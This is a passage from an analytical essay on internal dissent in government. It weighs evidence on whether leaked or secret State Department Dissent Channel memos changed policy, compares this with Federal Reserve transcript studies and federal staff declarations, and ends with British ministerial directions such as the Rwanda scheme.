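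The dates also weaken this case. In Salon, Gurman says the channel was created in the wake of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that newspapers began to publish in June 1971. The instructions of November 1971 and the formal launch the next April came after that, but the department had already announced the right to dissent in February 1971. The office that answers dissents was also the Open Forum's idea, so people who wanted more influence designed part of the system she describes. Macomber may have wanted fewer leaks while the Open Forum wanted more readers, and the channel could have served both aims.

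It is also hard to say what would count against her theory. If a secret cable changes a policy, the channel has served its stated purpose, but if it changes nothing, she takes that as a sign of containment. The theory needs separate evidence that officials leak less because they have the channel. The low rate of known leaks is weak evidence of this. Up to 2017 officials had sent about 400 messages, and less than 1% are known to have leaked soon after they were written, namely the Syria and travel-ban memos and perhaps one on Bosnia. But about 50 of the first 200 messages were on general topics such as housing allowances, which no newspaper would have wanted, and nobody knows how many of the officials who wrote the others would have called a reporter without the channel.

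The channel has failed to keep dissent by large groups out of the news. Gurman's book, quoted in The Baffler's *Fog Over Foggy Bottom*, credits the channel with ensuring that dissent "would not be leaked to the public". Yet the legal website Lawfare posted the travel-ban draft. The Congressional Research Service found that this leak and the one over Syria had helped to widen political debate about both policies. The channel may even have made them bigger stories, because a formal dissent with 1,000 signatures is more newsworthy than diplomats grumbling about a president.

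Gurman herself sounded more forgiving of the channel in 2017. Writing in The Nation just after the White House attacked the travel-ban dissenters, she called it a "détente" between diplomats and presidents. Few dissenters had lost their jobs under it, and many had advanced in their careers. She feared that the Trump administration was ending the arrangement, which suggests she thought diplomats had gained at least some safety from it.

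A channel designed to contain dissent can still carry a good argument to the person who needs it. Boyatt addressed his memo to Kissinger, and Lewis wrote that Kissinger "had the opportunity to consider" it. Almost 30 years after the Cyprus crisis, at a lunch for retired diplomats, Kissinger said Boyatt had written "a prescient memorandum that did not receive the attention it deserved".

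## Did leaked memos change more than secret ones?

Kissinger praised Boyatt almost 30 years too late to help Cyprus. Boyatt thought a leak might have done more good at the time, and the three views differ on whether he was right.

If publicity moves leaders, they should change policy more often after a leak than after a private dissent. A leader who gives way to the threat of a leak usually prevents it, so that threat's successes should be among the secret memos, on subjects that would have embarrassed the leader. Defenders of confidentiality also expect secret memos to succeed, but on any subject where the author had something new to say, embarrassing or not. Gurman would expect few memos of either kind to succeed, and hardly any secret ones.

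### The known cases in four groups

Two more secret dissents belong among the successes. In early 2013 the diplomat David Holmes wrote that the State Department's division of responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan "hindered our diplomatic effectiveness". According to POGO, the cable led the department's leaders to reassess the arrangement. The Obama administration reportedly planned to close the special office that Holmes had criticised, and the Trump administration closed it. AFSA's *2024 Awards for Constructive Dissent* (2024) honours David Houston for a cable on digital assets. The Secretary of State and other senior officials agreed with several of his findings, "setting the stage" for policy changes.

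Two other dissents also failed. Bird mentions a 1972 cable in which Jack Perry protested the bombing of North Vietnam. About five years after the invasion of Iraq, Joseph Cassidy, who later wrote about the Syria memo, used the Dissent Channel to challenge the Baghdad embassy's political strategy. He heard that someone had raised his message at a National Security Council meeting. Much later, policy planning staff told him it had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

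In the table, "leaked" means the memo reached the press while leaders could still have changed the policy. "Change" means leaders did at least part of what the memo's authors wanted, and nothing else obviously explains it.

| | Change | No change |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaked** | None clearly; the Bosnia letter of 1993 is disputed | Cambodia, 1970; Dacca, 1971; Syria, 2016; travel ban, 2017; Gaza, 2023; USAID, 2025; British letter on Gaza, 2025 |
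| **Secret** | Panama road signs; UN budget votes, 1984; Afghanistan and Pakistan offices, 2013; digital assets, by 2024 | North Vietnam, 1972; Burundi, 1972; My Lai, 1972; Cyprus, 1974; reporting from Vietnam, 1974; congressional travel, 1974; Sudan, 1975; Khmer Rouge, 1979; historical documents, 1980; Bosnia cable, 1992; Iraq, about 2008 |

Four of the 15 secret dissents brought some change, compared with none of the eight leaked ones, or one if the Bosnia letter counts. The Iraq dissents of 2003 and 2004 are hard to classify because three of the four authors resigned publicly.

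These cases include only 16 of the 404 Dissent Channel messages that Berndt and Holzer count from 1972 to 2017. Adding Purcell's dozen cables and every other message that Bird mentions would still leave more than 350 that nobody outside the government can classify.

### What the department wrote back

At least five of the secret memos that failed, including the dissents on Cyprus and congressional travel, come from files that the National Security Archive obtained by suing the State Department. These files are unusually useful because they include the replies to the memos.

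In the spring of 1972 the Tutsi-led government of Burundi answered a Hutu uprising with mass killings of Hutu. On 7 July an officer at the American embassy in Honduras objected to the American policy of staying out. William Cargo, head of the planning staff, replied within two weeks in a letter later released by the National Security Archive. He listed $80,000 of relief supplies, appeals to African leaders and support for a UN mission, and concluded that the American government was "doing the maximum within its limited capabilities". The drafting marks indicate that the Africa bureau, whose policy the officer had criticised, helped write the letter and approved it.

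Cargo also mentioned a $50,000 grant for refugees, which the department had made on 14 July, a week after the dissent. The dissent could have sped up the grant, but Cargo didn't connect the two, and the department had been following the refugee problem anyway.

Peaslee (1972), in *U.S. Government Responsibility for My Lai*, protested that the executive branch had done nothing on its own to discipline the soldiers who massacred Vietnamese villagers in 1968. Alexander Peaslee, who was retiring as head of the consulate in Halifax, Canada, wanted every Foreign Service officer to receive the message, hoping to create pressure against further atrocities. Cargo replied in 11 days that senior officials had seen it. He kept its restricted marking because the Dissent Channel was "intended for internal expression of views". Of the replies in the group, this one best supports Gurman's theory, because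 Cargo refused to give Peaslee the large audience he wanted.

The next case, also involving Vietnam, is a September 1974 complaint in the State Department's *Dissent Message*. It came from an officer in Belgrade who had just spent six months in South Vietnam. The officer had written of suspecting that local officials there permitted or even planned a demonstration that ended an investigation into the shelling of a school. The consulate softened that passage, and the embassy in Saigon deleted it before reporting to Washington. The officer asked for a panel to investigate such distortions. The department declined, pointing out that its Inspector General already dealt with such issues.

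A much smaller complaint, the State Department's *Decontrol and Release of LOU and Unclassified Material* (1977), argued that offices were using the marking "Limited Official Use" to hide embarrassing papers. The official who wrote it had wanted to show a law school class an unclassified cable about human rights, but could not find anyone with the authority to release it. The department took more than five months to reply in full. It conceded that there was no specific legal basis for marking most of these documents, and the planning staff passed the complaint to the committee that was updating the rules. It is unclear whether the committee acted on it. Even so, the official got more from this slow reply than others did from the two quick ones in 1972, so the speed of a reply is a poor measure of influence.

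### Why the comparison misleads

The secret memos in the table seem to have done better than the leaked ones, but those that succeeded were about road signs, voting instructions, office responsibilities and digital assets. The leaked memos were about wars and about policies that a president had chosen and defended in public. Officials feel strongly about those policies and many are willing to sign, so the memos often leak, but presidents are also least likely to abandon those policies.

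A fairer comparison would include only disputes over major policies. Neither the leaked memos nor the secret cables on North Vietnam, Cyprus and Iraq clearly changed any of those policies. The Khmer Rouge dissent came closest, by changing Vance's mind for a while. Minor policies can't be compared because the table has no leaked memos about small matters such as road signs. The apparent advantage of secrecy may therefore come entirely from differences in subject matter.

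Another problem is that a refusal can cause a leak. The Bosnia signers left their Monday meeting with Christopher convinced that nothing would change, and the letter was in the newspaper that Thursday. The British letter reached the BBC after the department's heads had answered it. The leak cannot explain the first refusal in either case. The travel-ban message, however, leaked before its organisers had delivered it, though whoever leaked it may have expected a refusal.

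The way people find out about secret dissents also distorts the comparison. Holmes and Houston are known because the diplomats' association gave them awards, and the association would want to describe the dissents it honored as influential. But a leader who quietly took an official's advice has no reason to announce it.

The hardest problem is that a successful threat leaves no leak to observe. Suppose officials write 100 memos, none of which persuades anyone. Leaders give way on 40 of them purely because they fear a leak and refuse the other 60. An accepted memo has a 10% chance of leaking anyway, and a refused one has a 50% chance. The results would be:

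| | Policy changed | Policy unchanged | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaked** | 4 | 30 | 12% |
| **Secret** | 36 | 30 | 55% |

Fear of leaks produced all 40 changes, although only four followed memos that leaked. The other 36 followed memos that stayed secret, so someone who could see only the 34 leaked memos would miss them. A reader of this table would probably conclude, mistakenly, that leaks are useless and that dissenters should keep quiet.

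If leaders instead had no fear of leaks and accepted the same 40 memos because the arguments were good, the table would be identical, as long as the chances of a leak stayed the same. Counting cases therefore cannot show whether leaders accepted memos out of fear or because they were persuaded, even with complete records of which memos leaked and which succeeded.

The dispute over UN budget votes still suggests that persuasion worked, because a leak would have done so little harm. But successes like that are also the ones officials can safely talk about. If a Secretary of State once gave way to avoid a scandal, the people involved would have good reason to keep it secret.

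### Influence short of a changed decision

Kerry met ten of the Syria signers five days after the newspapers quoted their memo. Christopher met the Bosnia signers three days after receiving their letter, before anyone had leaked it. Bogue had a friend in the Secretary's office who made sure Christopher got the letter. A leak may help dissenters who don't have such a contact.

A secret dissent can also win support below the department's leaders. In 2017 Elzar Camper, a security specialist, proposed giving the department's diplomatic security bureau more power to vet visa applicants. The leaders did not engage with Camper's main concerns, but the bureau used some of the recommendations in meetings with National Security Council officials. Jefferson Smith, an officer in Kuwait, asked for fairer pay for local staff and won them a 22 percent raise, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2016),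 though the worldwide policy stayed the same. Smith may not have used the Dissent Channel.

Publicity seems to matter more in Congress, which normally doesn't see dissent cables. After the travel-ban message leaked, several senators wrote to Rex Tillerson that Sean Spicer's "get with the program" remark "seems intended as a veiled threat". The senators were supporting the signers, but they objected to how the White House treated dissenters rather than to the ban itself.

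Dissenters may also gain a good reputation later, even without a leak. Boyatt and Holmes both received awards for secret dissents. Rubin (2013), in *Regarding Intervention in Bosnia*, called the effect of his dissent on his career "entirely positive", although he thought the award for it had probably lost him one assignment. Bogue told a prospective boss about the letter so that it would not surprise him, and he said he counted it in her favour. Such recognition may encourage other dissenters, but it doesn't change the policy that the original dissenters opposed.

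### Did a Bosnia dissent lead to Dayton?

The Congressional Research Service reports that a leaked Bosnia dissent was credited with helping to bring about the Dayton agreement, but it does not say who gave that credit. If the dissent was the April 1993 letter, the agreement came 31 months later.

At first, policy moved away from what the signers wanted. In July 1993 the administration embraced a plan to partition Bosnia along ethnic lines. On 20 August a senior official told Stephen Walker, the Croatia desk officer, that the United States would privately press the Bosnian Muslims to accept it. Walker resigned three days later. Explaining his decision to another diplomat, he said that policymakers understood the objections and "were determined not to change policy". He also said that they had frozen his office out of decisions because they suspected it of leaking. If so, publicity may have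 further reduced the influence of the people working most closely on the war.

Rubin claims less than the Congressional Research Service. He says the dissent did not change policy directly but "helped create the climate" for the shift that came after Richard Holbrooke returned to Washington to run the European bureau. The dissent may have helped, but so did many other things, including years of television pictures from Sarajevo. More senior people were also objecting, including Madeleine Albright and Warren Zimmermann, a former ambassador in Belgrade who now headed the refugee bureau. Zimmermann had dissented privately to the Secretary some months before. Bogue learned of Zimmermann's dissent only after the leak, when he called her in to say that the signers were not alone.

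Bogue says that the government had done most of what the letter suggested within about a year, but she has "always been reluctant to claim that the dissent changed policy", because so much else had happened in Bosnia. Her judgement is the most convincing, partly because she had an obvious reason to claim more. The letter may have added to the pressure for intervention, but there is no good evidence that the Dayton agreement would have come later or been different without it.

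### Did the travel-ban message affect the order or the courts?

The draft message could have influenced the order, since it was public more than a month before Trump issued the narrower version on 6 March 2017. But a federal judge had blocked the first order on 3 February, which gave the administration a much stronger reason to rewrite it. The diplomats' warnings about foreign relations might explain why the new version dropped Iraq from the list of countries. However, the Iraqi government and the Pentagon had also objected to Iraq's inclusion, so the change is weak evidence that the message had an effect.

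The judges in that first case had similar arguments in a sworn declaration by ten former national security officials, including Albright, Kerry and Susan Rice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Washington & Minnesota v. Trump*. The officials argued that no particular threat justified the order and that it harmed national security. A court can give more weight to named witnesses under oath than to an unsigned draft.

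In October 2017 the plaintiffs in Hawaii's challenge attached the message to their complaint as Exhibit 6, and it is listed in the appendix to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). The exhibits just before it are mostly about Trump's statements on Muslims. The plaintiffs' lawyers evidently thought the message would help, and they could not have used it if it had stayed secret. This is the clearest example of a leak achieving something that a private memo could not. But the listing does not show that any judge relied on the message, and the Supreme Court ruled for Trump.

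### Did the USAID cable prompt inquiries from Congress?

AFSA's award citation credits the March 2025 cable with prompting these inquiries but doesn't name a member of Congress, a committee, a letter or a date. AFSA was also a party to the wider dispute, having sued in February to stop the administration from dismantling the agency.

Congress had plenty of other reasons to ask questions. Democratic members had protested outside USAID's headquarters in early February, a month before the cable, and the administration had since cancelled most of the agency's awards. Some inquiries that followed the cable may not have resulted from it. A letter or hearing transcript in which a member cites the cable would be much better evidence. Marco Rubio's reported denial that the cable existed might help to find one, since he was probably answering a question, possibly from a member of Congress.

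The claim is compatible with the drafter Eric Burkett's view that the effort was apparently fruitless, because members of Congress can make inquiries and still fail to stop anything. Even the speaker who presented the award conceded that the cable "may not have yielded the change its authors sought", according to the USAID Alumni Association's *Rivkin Award Presentation 2025* (2025).

### Records that could settle the question

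A dated reply can show whether leaders had already decided when a memo leaked. Notes of senior meetings can show who raised the memo and what reasons they gave. To tell whether leaders feared exposure or were persuaded by the memo, a historian would also need evidence that they discussed exposure before they decided. A note from an aide advising the Secretary to offer the signers something because their memo was about to leak would be more useful than dozens of extra cases in the table.

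David Trask's 1980 dissent about the publication of historical documents comes closest to being fully documented. The Office of the Historian reconstructs it from dated memos and meeting notes, which make the outcome look less one-sided than the formal rejection of Trask's appeal suggests. At a meeting in early October, David Newsom, the Under Secretary for Political Affairs, questioned both sides. He kept some documents on Yugoslavia and NATO secret, but agreed with Trask's office that NATO military plans could be released once the National Security Council had been consulted. In June, Trask had made a mild threat of exposure by warning of "image problems" with academics, but the officials in charge went ahead with the review anyway.

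The call between Rogers and Kissinger about the Dacca telegram is the best record of leaders discussing a leak, but neither man did what the signers wanted. No known file shows a leader changing a policy for fear of a leak.

Historians have few records of recent dissents. In November 2021, the National Security Archive's *2021 Documents in Review* reported that no reply to a January dissent about the Capitol riot had become public. Oral histories like Bogue's help fill the gap, because interviewers in that series ask award winners what effect they had, but dissenters seldom know why a leader made a particular decision.

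Bosnia is a more promising place to look. The CIA's *Bosnia Intelligence and the Clinton Presidency* presents more than 300 declassified documents, including the conclusions of National Security Council meetings. Most date from around 1995, so they could show whether anyone still mentioned the letter as the administration moved toward Dayton. Papers from the spring of 1993 would be more useful, especially any notes from the days between Christopher's meeting with the signers and the leak. Those papers are more than 25 years old, so the government can no longer withhold them as internal deliberations.

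## Do leaks make officials less willing to dissent?

A count of leaked and secret memos leaves out the ones that officials decided not to write. If officials expect their words to appear in a newspaper, some will soften them and others will keep quiet, as Kopp fears. A leak that helps one dissenter could then keep several other warnings from reaching leaders.

Suppose officials would write 100 memos if memos always stayed secret, and leaders would act on 10 of them. If the threat of exposure raised the success rate to 15%, officials would still have to write at least 67 memos for the threat to bring about more changes. This assumes that the unwritten memos would have been as good as the rest. They could easily have been better, since a cautious official with a strong case may be the first to stop writing.

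Nobody has measured whether leaks make State Department officials less willing to dissent. The best measurements come from a committee of central bankers who learned that their private meetings would become public.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional reserve banks. All 19 speak at meetings, but only 12 vote at a time. From the 1970s, the staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had typed up the recordings and kept the transcripts. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish new ones after a five-year delay.

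Researchers can compare what the same people said when they expected secrecy and when they expected publication. Greenspan had told Congress that members could not debate properly if they had to worry about the release of "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions".

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested whether publicity discourages dissent, using 72 meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) from 1989 to 1997. They examined what members said about Chairman Alan Greenspan's proposals as well as how they voted, because members often objected aloud and then voted with him. In the corrected figures for Meade (2005), *The FOMC*, voting members voiced disagreement with his interest rate proposal 11.8% of the time but cast dissenting votes only 7.5%. Meade and Stasavage concluded that publishing the committee's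 debates had made members less willing to voice dissent.

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives the raw counts from Meade's data. Voting members voiced disagreement in 48 of 325 recorded opinions (about 15%) from 1989 to 1992, and in 27 of 320 (about 8%) from 1994 to 1997. If dissent memos fell by the same proportion, leaders who had acted on 10% of them would have to act on 17.5% of the remaining memos to act on as many as before.

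Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, doubt that publication caused the drop. Disagreement with Greenspan was already low, moderates had joined the committee, and Greenspan may have been seeking more agreement. In every transcript from 1978 to 2007, they counted the sentences containing words associated with reasoning. These made up 14.3% of sentences before the change and 18.6% after it, but the rise began when Greenspan became chairman in August 1987, six years too early for publication to explain it. Once they controlled for the chairman and the state of the economy, publication had no significant effect. But members can also give reasons for agreeing with the chairman, so this doesn't show that they still felt free to disagree.

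### Less argument and more homework

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat avoided the problem of changing membership by following only the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke. They separated each meeting's discussion of the economy, for which members prepare statements, from its discussion of policy, in which members respond to the chairman's proposal.

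The economy also changed after 1993, which could have affected what everyone said. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. The last column below shows how much more a member changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. All changes are percentages of the average before November 1993.

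| | Economic discussion, all members | Policy discussion, all members | Policy discussion, newcomers compared with veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% | +78% |

Members began giving longer speeches with more data and questioned each other less. The researchers estimate that newcomers also became about 3 percentage points less likely than veterans to disagree with Greenspan. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions and exaggerated the changes for members as a whole. The comparison between newcomers and veterans is more reliable, because the editing should have affected both groups.

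In the economic discussion, publication seems to have improved what newcomers said. Compared with veterans, they quoted 48% more numbers and covered a wider range of subjects, which suggests they had prepared more thoroughly. Colleagues, especially Greenspan, also became more likely to take up the subjects newcomers raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. However, they measured influence by whether colleagues picked up a newcomer's topics, which does not show that the newcomer was right.

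In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to estimate how often members were right, using 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 and a model in which members care about both policy and their own reputations. They found that publication led to worse recommendations in booms and better ones in recessions, and to better ones overall if both kinds of mistake matter equally. This was mainly because members suppressed their personal leanings toward high or low rates to look competent and unbiased. The researchers had to use the model to infer which recommendations were correct, so the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Still, some of the disagreement that disappeared after 1993 may have been bias that the committee was better off without.

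Some of the disagreement may also have moved into private meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002 whom Swank and colleagues quote, recalled that the governors met on the day before the committee did, without the presidents of the regional banks, and had "a serious exchange of ideas". Dissents voiced by governors fell from 17 to 5 between the two periods, a steeper drop than for the committee as a whole. But Hansen and colleagues got even stronger results when they looked only at the regional presidents, so these private meetings can't explain everything. The State Department official who was told in 2017 to ask for guidance by phone or in person could similarly avoid a written record. Such conversations can be frank, but they leave nothing for a later Secretary to read and don't oblige anyone to reply.

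### Why a leak is different

Fed members knew that the public would read everything they said, with their names attached, in about five years. Diplomats who write a dissent cable do not know whether it will leak, when, or in what form.

Ellen Meade, who spent 25 years at the Fed, said in a 2026 interview that the delay before publication should be long enough to stop members worrying that "someone is going to read this right away" (Hays, *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*). The Bank of England chose eight years. It also took the advice of Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chairman, and stopped recording the first day of its meetings so that members could try out half-formed judgements.

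A leak usually comes within days or weeks, while the leader whom the memo criticises still controls the author's next assignment. That should frighten officials more than a transcript due in five years. But dissent cables rarely leak. Someone who signs a cable alone has good reason to expect it to stay secret, and since the 1990s newspapers have usually left out signers' names. People who sign a memo with hundreds of others presumably know that it may leak, and some may be counting on it.

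Leaks probably do less than scheduled publication to improve the quality of advice. Fed members had a reason to prepare for every meeting because they knew outsiders would eventually read every transcript. A small chance of a leak gives officials much less reason to check their figures, and those who write dissent cables have usually thought about them carefully anyway. The Fed studies show that exposure can discourage disagreement, but because they examined scheduled publication, we can't use them to estimate how much a leak discourages it.

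### Leaks and leaders at the State Department

At the State Department, leaders seem to affect officials' willingness to dissent more than leaks do. Use of the Dissent Channel fell steeply between 1977 and 1983. None of the leaks described earlier happened in that period, but Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter, who was more tolerant of dissent.

Diplomats kept signing group dissents after the Syria cable leaked in June 2016. About 1,000 of them signed the travel-ban message seven months later. The leak may have deterred people who would have written alone, but without yearly counts for this period, nobody outside the department can tell.

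Eric Rubin, who signed the Bosnia letter in 1993 and led AFSA, the diplomats' union, from 2019 to 2023, wrote that Antony Blinken had "revived the Dissent Channel, and read every message" (Rubin 2025). If the channel needed reviving in 2021, people must have lost interest or confidence in it before then. The two leaks of 2016 and 2017 could have caused that, but so could Sean Spicer's threat and the new administration's distrust of diplomats, which came at almost the same time. The recovery is easier to interpret because leaks continued under Blinken, including the Gaza memos of 2023. Officials therefore seem to have been willing to use a channel that leaked when they thought the Secretary was reading their messages.

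Exposure has silenced American diplomats most clearly when the government also punished them. Under pressure from Senator Joseph McCarthy in the 1950s, the State Department fired or sidelined hundreds of employees, some for reporting unwelcome facts or holding unpopular views. Kopp quotes a 1961 editorial in the diplomats' magazine about an officer who learns that his reports may be "distorted and publicly held against him". Most officers avoided risks, and they had reason to fear publicity because they had seen their own department give in to it.

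The evidence from 2025 also points to punishment. AFSA's *At the Breaking Point* (2025) presents a survey from August and September, shortly after the department laid off more than 200 members of the Foreign Service in one day. Of the respondents, 98% reported lower morale than in January. Among those reconsidering their careers, 65% blamed the politicisation of the workforce and 41% feared being personally targeted. The department had also started rating employees on their "fidelity" to the administration, which 77% of respondents called a major or moderate concern. That rating is hard to reconcile with the promise that supervisors will not mark anyone down for the opinions in a dissent cable, because a supervisor could technically keep the promise and still give a dissenter a poor score for fidelity.

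Shinn (2025) reports in *U.S. Foreign Service at the Breaking Point* that about 2,100 people responded to the survey, roughly a third of AFSA's active-duty members. Unhappy members were probably more likely to answer. AFSA was also in a dispute with the administration, which had taken away collective bargaining rights from much of the Foreign Service. The survey is good evidence that many diplomats were afraid, but weaker evidence of how many.

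None of these figures measures use of the Dissent Channel. Even a sharp fall in the number of cables would be hard to interpret, because AFSA estimates that up to a quarter of the Foreign Service left in 2025, presumably including some likely dissenters. Rubin thinks the administration used fear deliberately, both to make people leave and to keep the rest from disagreeing. AFSA's president, John Dinkelman, said on a Lawfare podcast that the threat of retaliation is "going to close people down", and neither he nor Rubin blamed leaks.

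### When blocked reports reach the press

Leaks can also result from a lack of candour, as David Halberstam argued about Vietnam. Kenneth Quinn, a retired ambassador, recalled that officers there who expressed doubts about American policy had "considerable difficulty getting their reporting telegrams approved". Many officers left, and Kopp cites a count of 266 resignations from the Foreign Service in 1968, four-fifths of them by junior officers.

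Something similar seems to have happened at the American embassy in Jerusalem. In late March 2026 Israel quietly approved more settlements in the occupied West Bank than it ever had at one time. Embassy staff thought this might cross President Trump's stated red line against annexation, and they drafted an urgent report for Washington. The New York Times reported on 8 October, citing three American officials briefed on what happened, that David Milstein, a senior aide to Ambassador Mike Huckabee, had blocked the report (excerpted in CLG News, *U.S. Diplomat Suppressed and Altered Reports Critical of Israel*, 2026). About a dozen people who dealt with Milstein said that he had repeatedly suppressed or rewritten reports to make the Israeli government look better.

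Washington's policymakers could therefore read about the settlement report in a newspaper six months after they should have received it. The Times describes a political motive for the suppression, whereas in Saigon it was fear of leaks that distorted reporting. This case thus shows only that suppression can lead to press stories, and the people who talked may have had other grievances against Milstein. The staff could in principle have used the Dissent Channel, since an ambassador has to forward a dissent cable. But the channel is for people who think a policy is wrong, and they were trying to report a fact that might have helped Trump enforce his own policy.

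### Staff who signed in public

In the summer of 2025 employees at several other federal agencies dissented publicly rather than confidentially. On 9 June staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, published the Bethesda Declaration against cuts to research and political interference in it. They chose the name to mock their director, Jay Bhattacharya, who had co-written the Great Barrington Declaration against Covid lockdowns. Bhattacharya disputed their claims but said that respectful dissent was productive.

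Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed on 30 June with a declaration accusing their leaders of ignoring science. Within days the EPA put about 140 of them on leave. It later fired several and suspended others without pay. On 25 August about 180 current and former employees of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) warned that cuts and inexperienced leadership could lead to another disaster like Hurricane Katrina. FEMA put about 30 of them on leave the next day. It reinstated some in early December, then suspended them again within hours.

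The signers could choose whether to give their names, so the share who withheld them is a rough measure of fear. About 90 of 340 signers gave their names at NIH, 170 of 270 at the EPA and 35 of 180 at FEMA. The drop from 63% at the EPA to 19% at FEMA is what one would expect after the EPA punished signers. But only 27% had given their names at NIH, before any of these agencies had punished anyone for signing, so differences between the agencies may explain much of the drop. Hundreds of people supported a public protest, but most of those at NIH and FEMA did so only if their bosses could not identify them.

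Six of the employees the EPA fired appealed that December to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' complaints, arguing that the agency had violated their right to free speech. They may have a better constitutional argument than someone punished for a private memo. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled against a prosecutor who said his bosses had retaliated against him for an internal memo questioning a search warrant. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, though it can protect them when they speak as citizens. A dissent cable might count as either kind of speech, since it is about the writer's work but nobody's job requires them to write one.

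## Dissent made public by rule or by Congress

An official's objection can also become public because a rule requires or permits its publication, or because a legislature demands the document. In theory, publication by rule gives an objector more leverage than a leak does, because a leader who gives way to a dissent memo can't be sure that nobody will leak it anyway. Under a rule, the leader knows in advance what will be published and how to prevent it.

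### British ministers who overrule their officials in writing

The permanent secretary, the top official in a British government department, is normally also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) defines the four tests this spending must meet. Regularity means following the law and the Treasury's rules. Propriety means meeting high standards of public conduct and respecting Parliament's intentions. Value for money concerns the benefit to the government as a whole, and feasibility means the department can carry out the plan accurately, sustainably and on time.

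An accounting officer who thinks a plan fails a test first tries to settle the matter with the minister. If the minister insists, the official asks for a written order, or ministerial direction. The official must then obey it, and the minister becomes answerable for the decision. According to the government's list, *Ministerial Directions*, directions have been presumed public since 2011 unless the matter must stay confidential. In confidential cases, HM Treasury says, the official sends the papers to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, explains the need for secrecy and estimates when it will end.

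Ministers still have some control over when directions are published. Durrant complains in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* (2021) that some stayed unpublished for many months, including one on London's proposed Garden Bridge. When a member of Parliament asked whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024, HM Treasury replied in *Ministerial Powers* (2026) that it does not publish that information.

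The government began publishing directions routinely after a dispute over the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which Slack (2012) describes. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the head of Britain's overseas aid agency, objected that the dam would cost £100 million more than necessary. The Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, found that Margaret Thatcher had promised the money to Malaysia's prime minister, and he directed Lankester to go ahead. An audit report revealed the direction in 1993. Questions about it exposed a link between Thatcher's offer and an arms deal, and a campaign group took the government to court. The court ruled the aid unlawful because the project was economically unsound, which was close to Lankester's objection. The publicity probably made the lawsuit possible, though it came two years too late to affect Hurd's decision.

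Slack counted 54 ministerial directions in the two decades to 2012, including nine in 2009, during the financial crisis. The total since 1990 had reached 88 by September 2020, according to *Why did HMRC’s Jim Harra challenge the Chancellor’s spending plans?*, an article from ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) gives seven for 2018, five for 2019 and 19 for 2020. Durrant attributes 14 of the 2020 directions to the pandemic.

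These totals are a poor measure of disagreement. One direction let the Ministry of Defence spend £500 on flights to Croatia so a man could attend the trial of those accused of murdering his son, a British serviceman. In 2025 the permanent secretary of the business department agreed with the minister about rescuing British Steel, but needed a direction because there was no time to assess the plan against the four tests.

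### The Rwanda scheme

In April 2022 the British government announced that it would send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, hoping to deter others from crossing the Channel in small boats. Matthew Rycroft, the Home Office's permanent secretary, wrote to the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, about the cost. An online guide to the civil service, also called *Ministerial Directions*, quotes Rycroft as saying he did "not believe sufficient evidence can be obtained" that the deterrent effect would be large enough to make the policy value for money. He did not object on the other three grounds. Patel replied that a lack of modelling should not block a policy that could save lives, and issued the direction. The government published both letters within days.

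The letters gave the scheme's opponents an official source to quote, but the government went ahead. Judges stopped the first flight that June, and in November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled the scheme unlawful because Rwanda was not a safe place to send refugees. Rycroft's letter had not disputed Rwanda's safety. A new government cancelled the scheme in July 2024 and put its cost at £700 million. Only four people had gone to Rwanda under it, all of them volunteers. Rycroft's doubts about value for money look sensible in hindsight, though the scheme barely operated, so there is no way to tell whether it would have deterred anyone.

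Rycroft kept his job for almost three more years. Asking for a direction is far safer than leaking, because it is part of the accounting officer's duty, but it still carries some risk. In 2016 the permanent secretary at the transport department learned that his insistence on a direction for the Garden Bridge was causing "frustration" in the Prime Minister's office. Lankester warned that a direction "doesn't let you off", and remembered rough treatment from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

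### How often the prospect of a direction changes a plan

Durrant, who worked at the Institute for Government, a think tank, says that ministers warned in this way "normally" choose another option. ICAEW mentions a rumour that officials draft many more requests than they send, because ministers change their minds first. Neither gives a number, and the government may not have one. The Prime Minister told Parliament in 1999 that nobody kept a central record of officials' formal notes of dissent unless a direction followed (Hansard, 1999). The public list therefore contains only the cases in which the minister went ahead, the same gap found in a list of leaked memos.

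The earlier inequality suggests that the threat could be strong. A minister who overrules the accounting officer can expect publication, so p0 is close to 1. A minister who drops the plan never issues a direction, so p1 is close to 0. If publication would do 10 units of harm, the threat is worth almost 10, compared with 3 in the first example of a leak.

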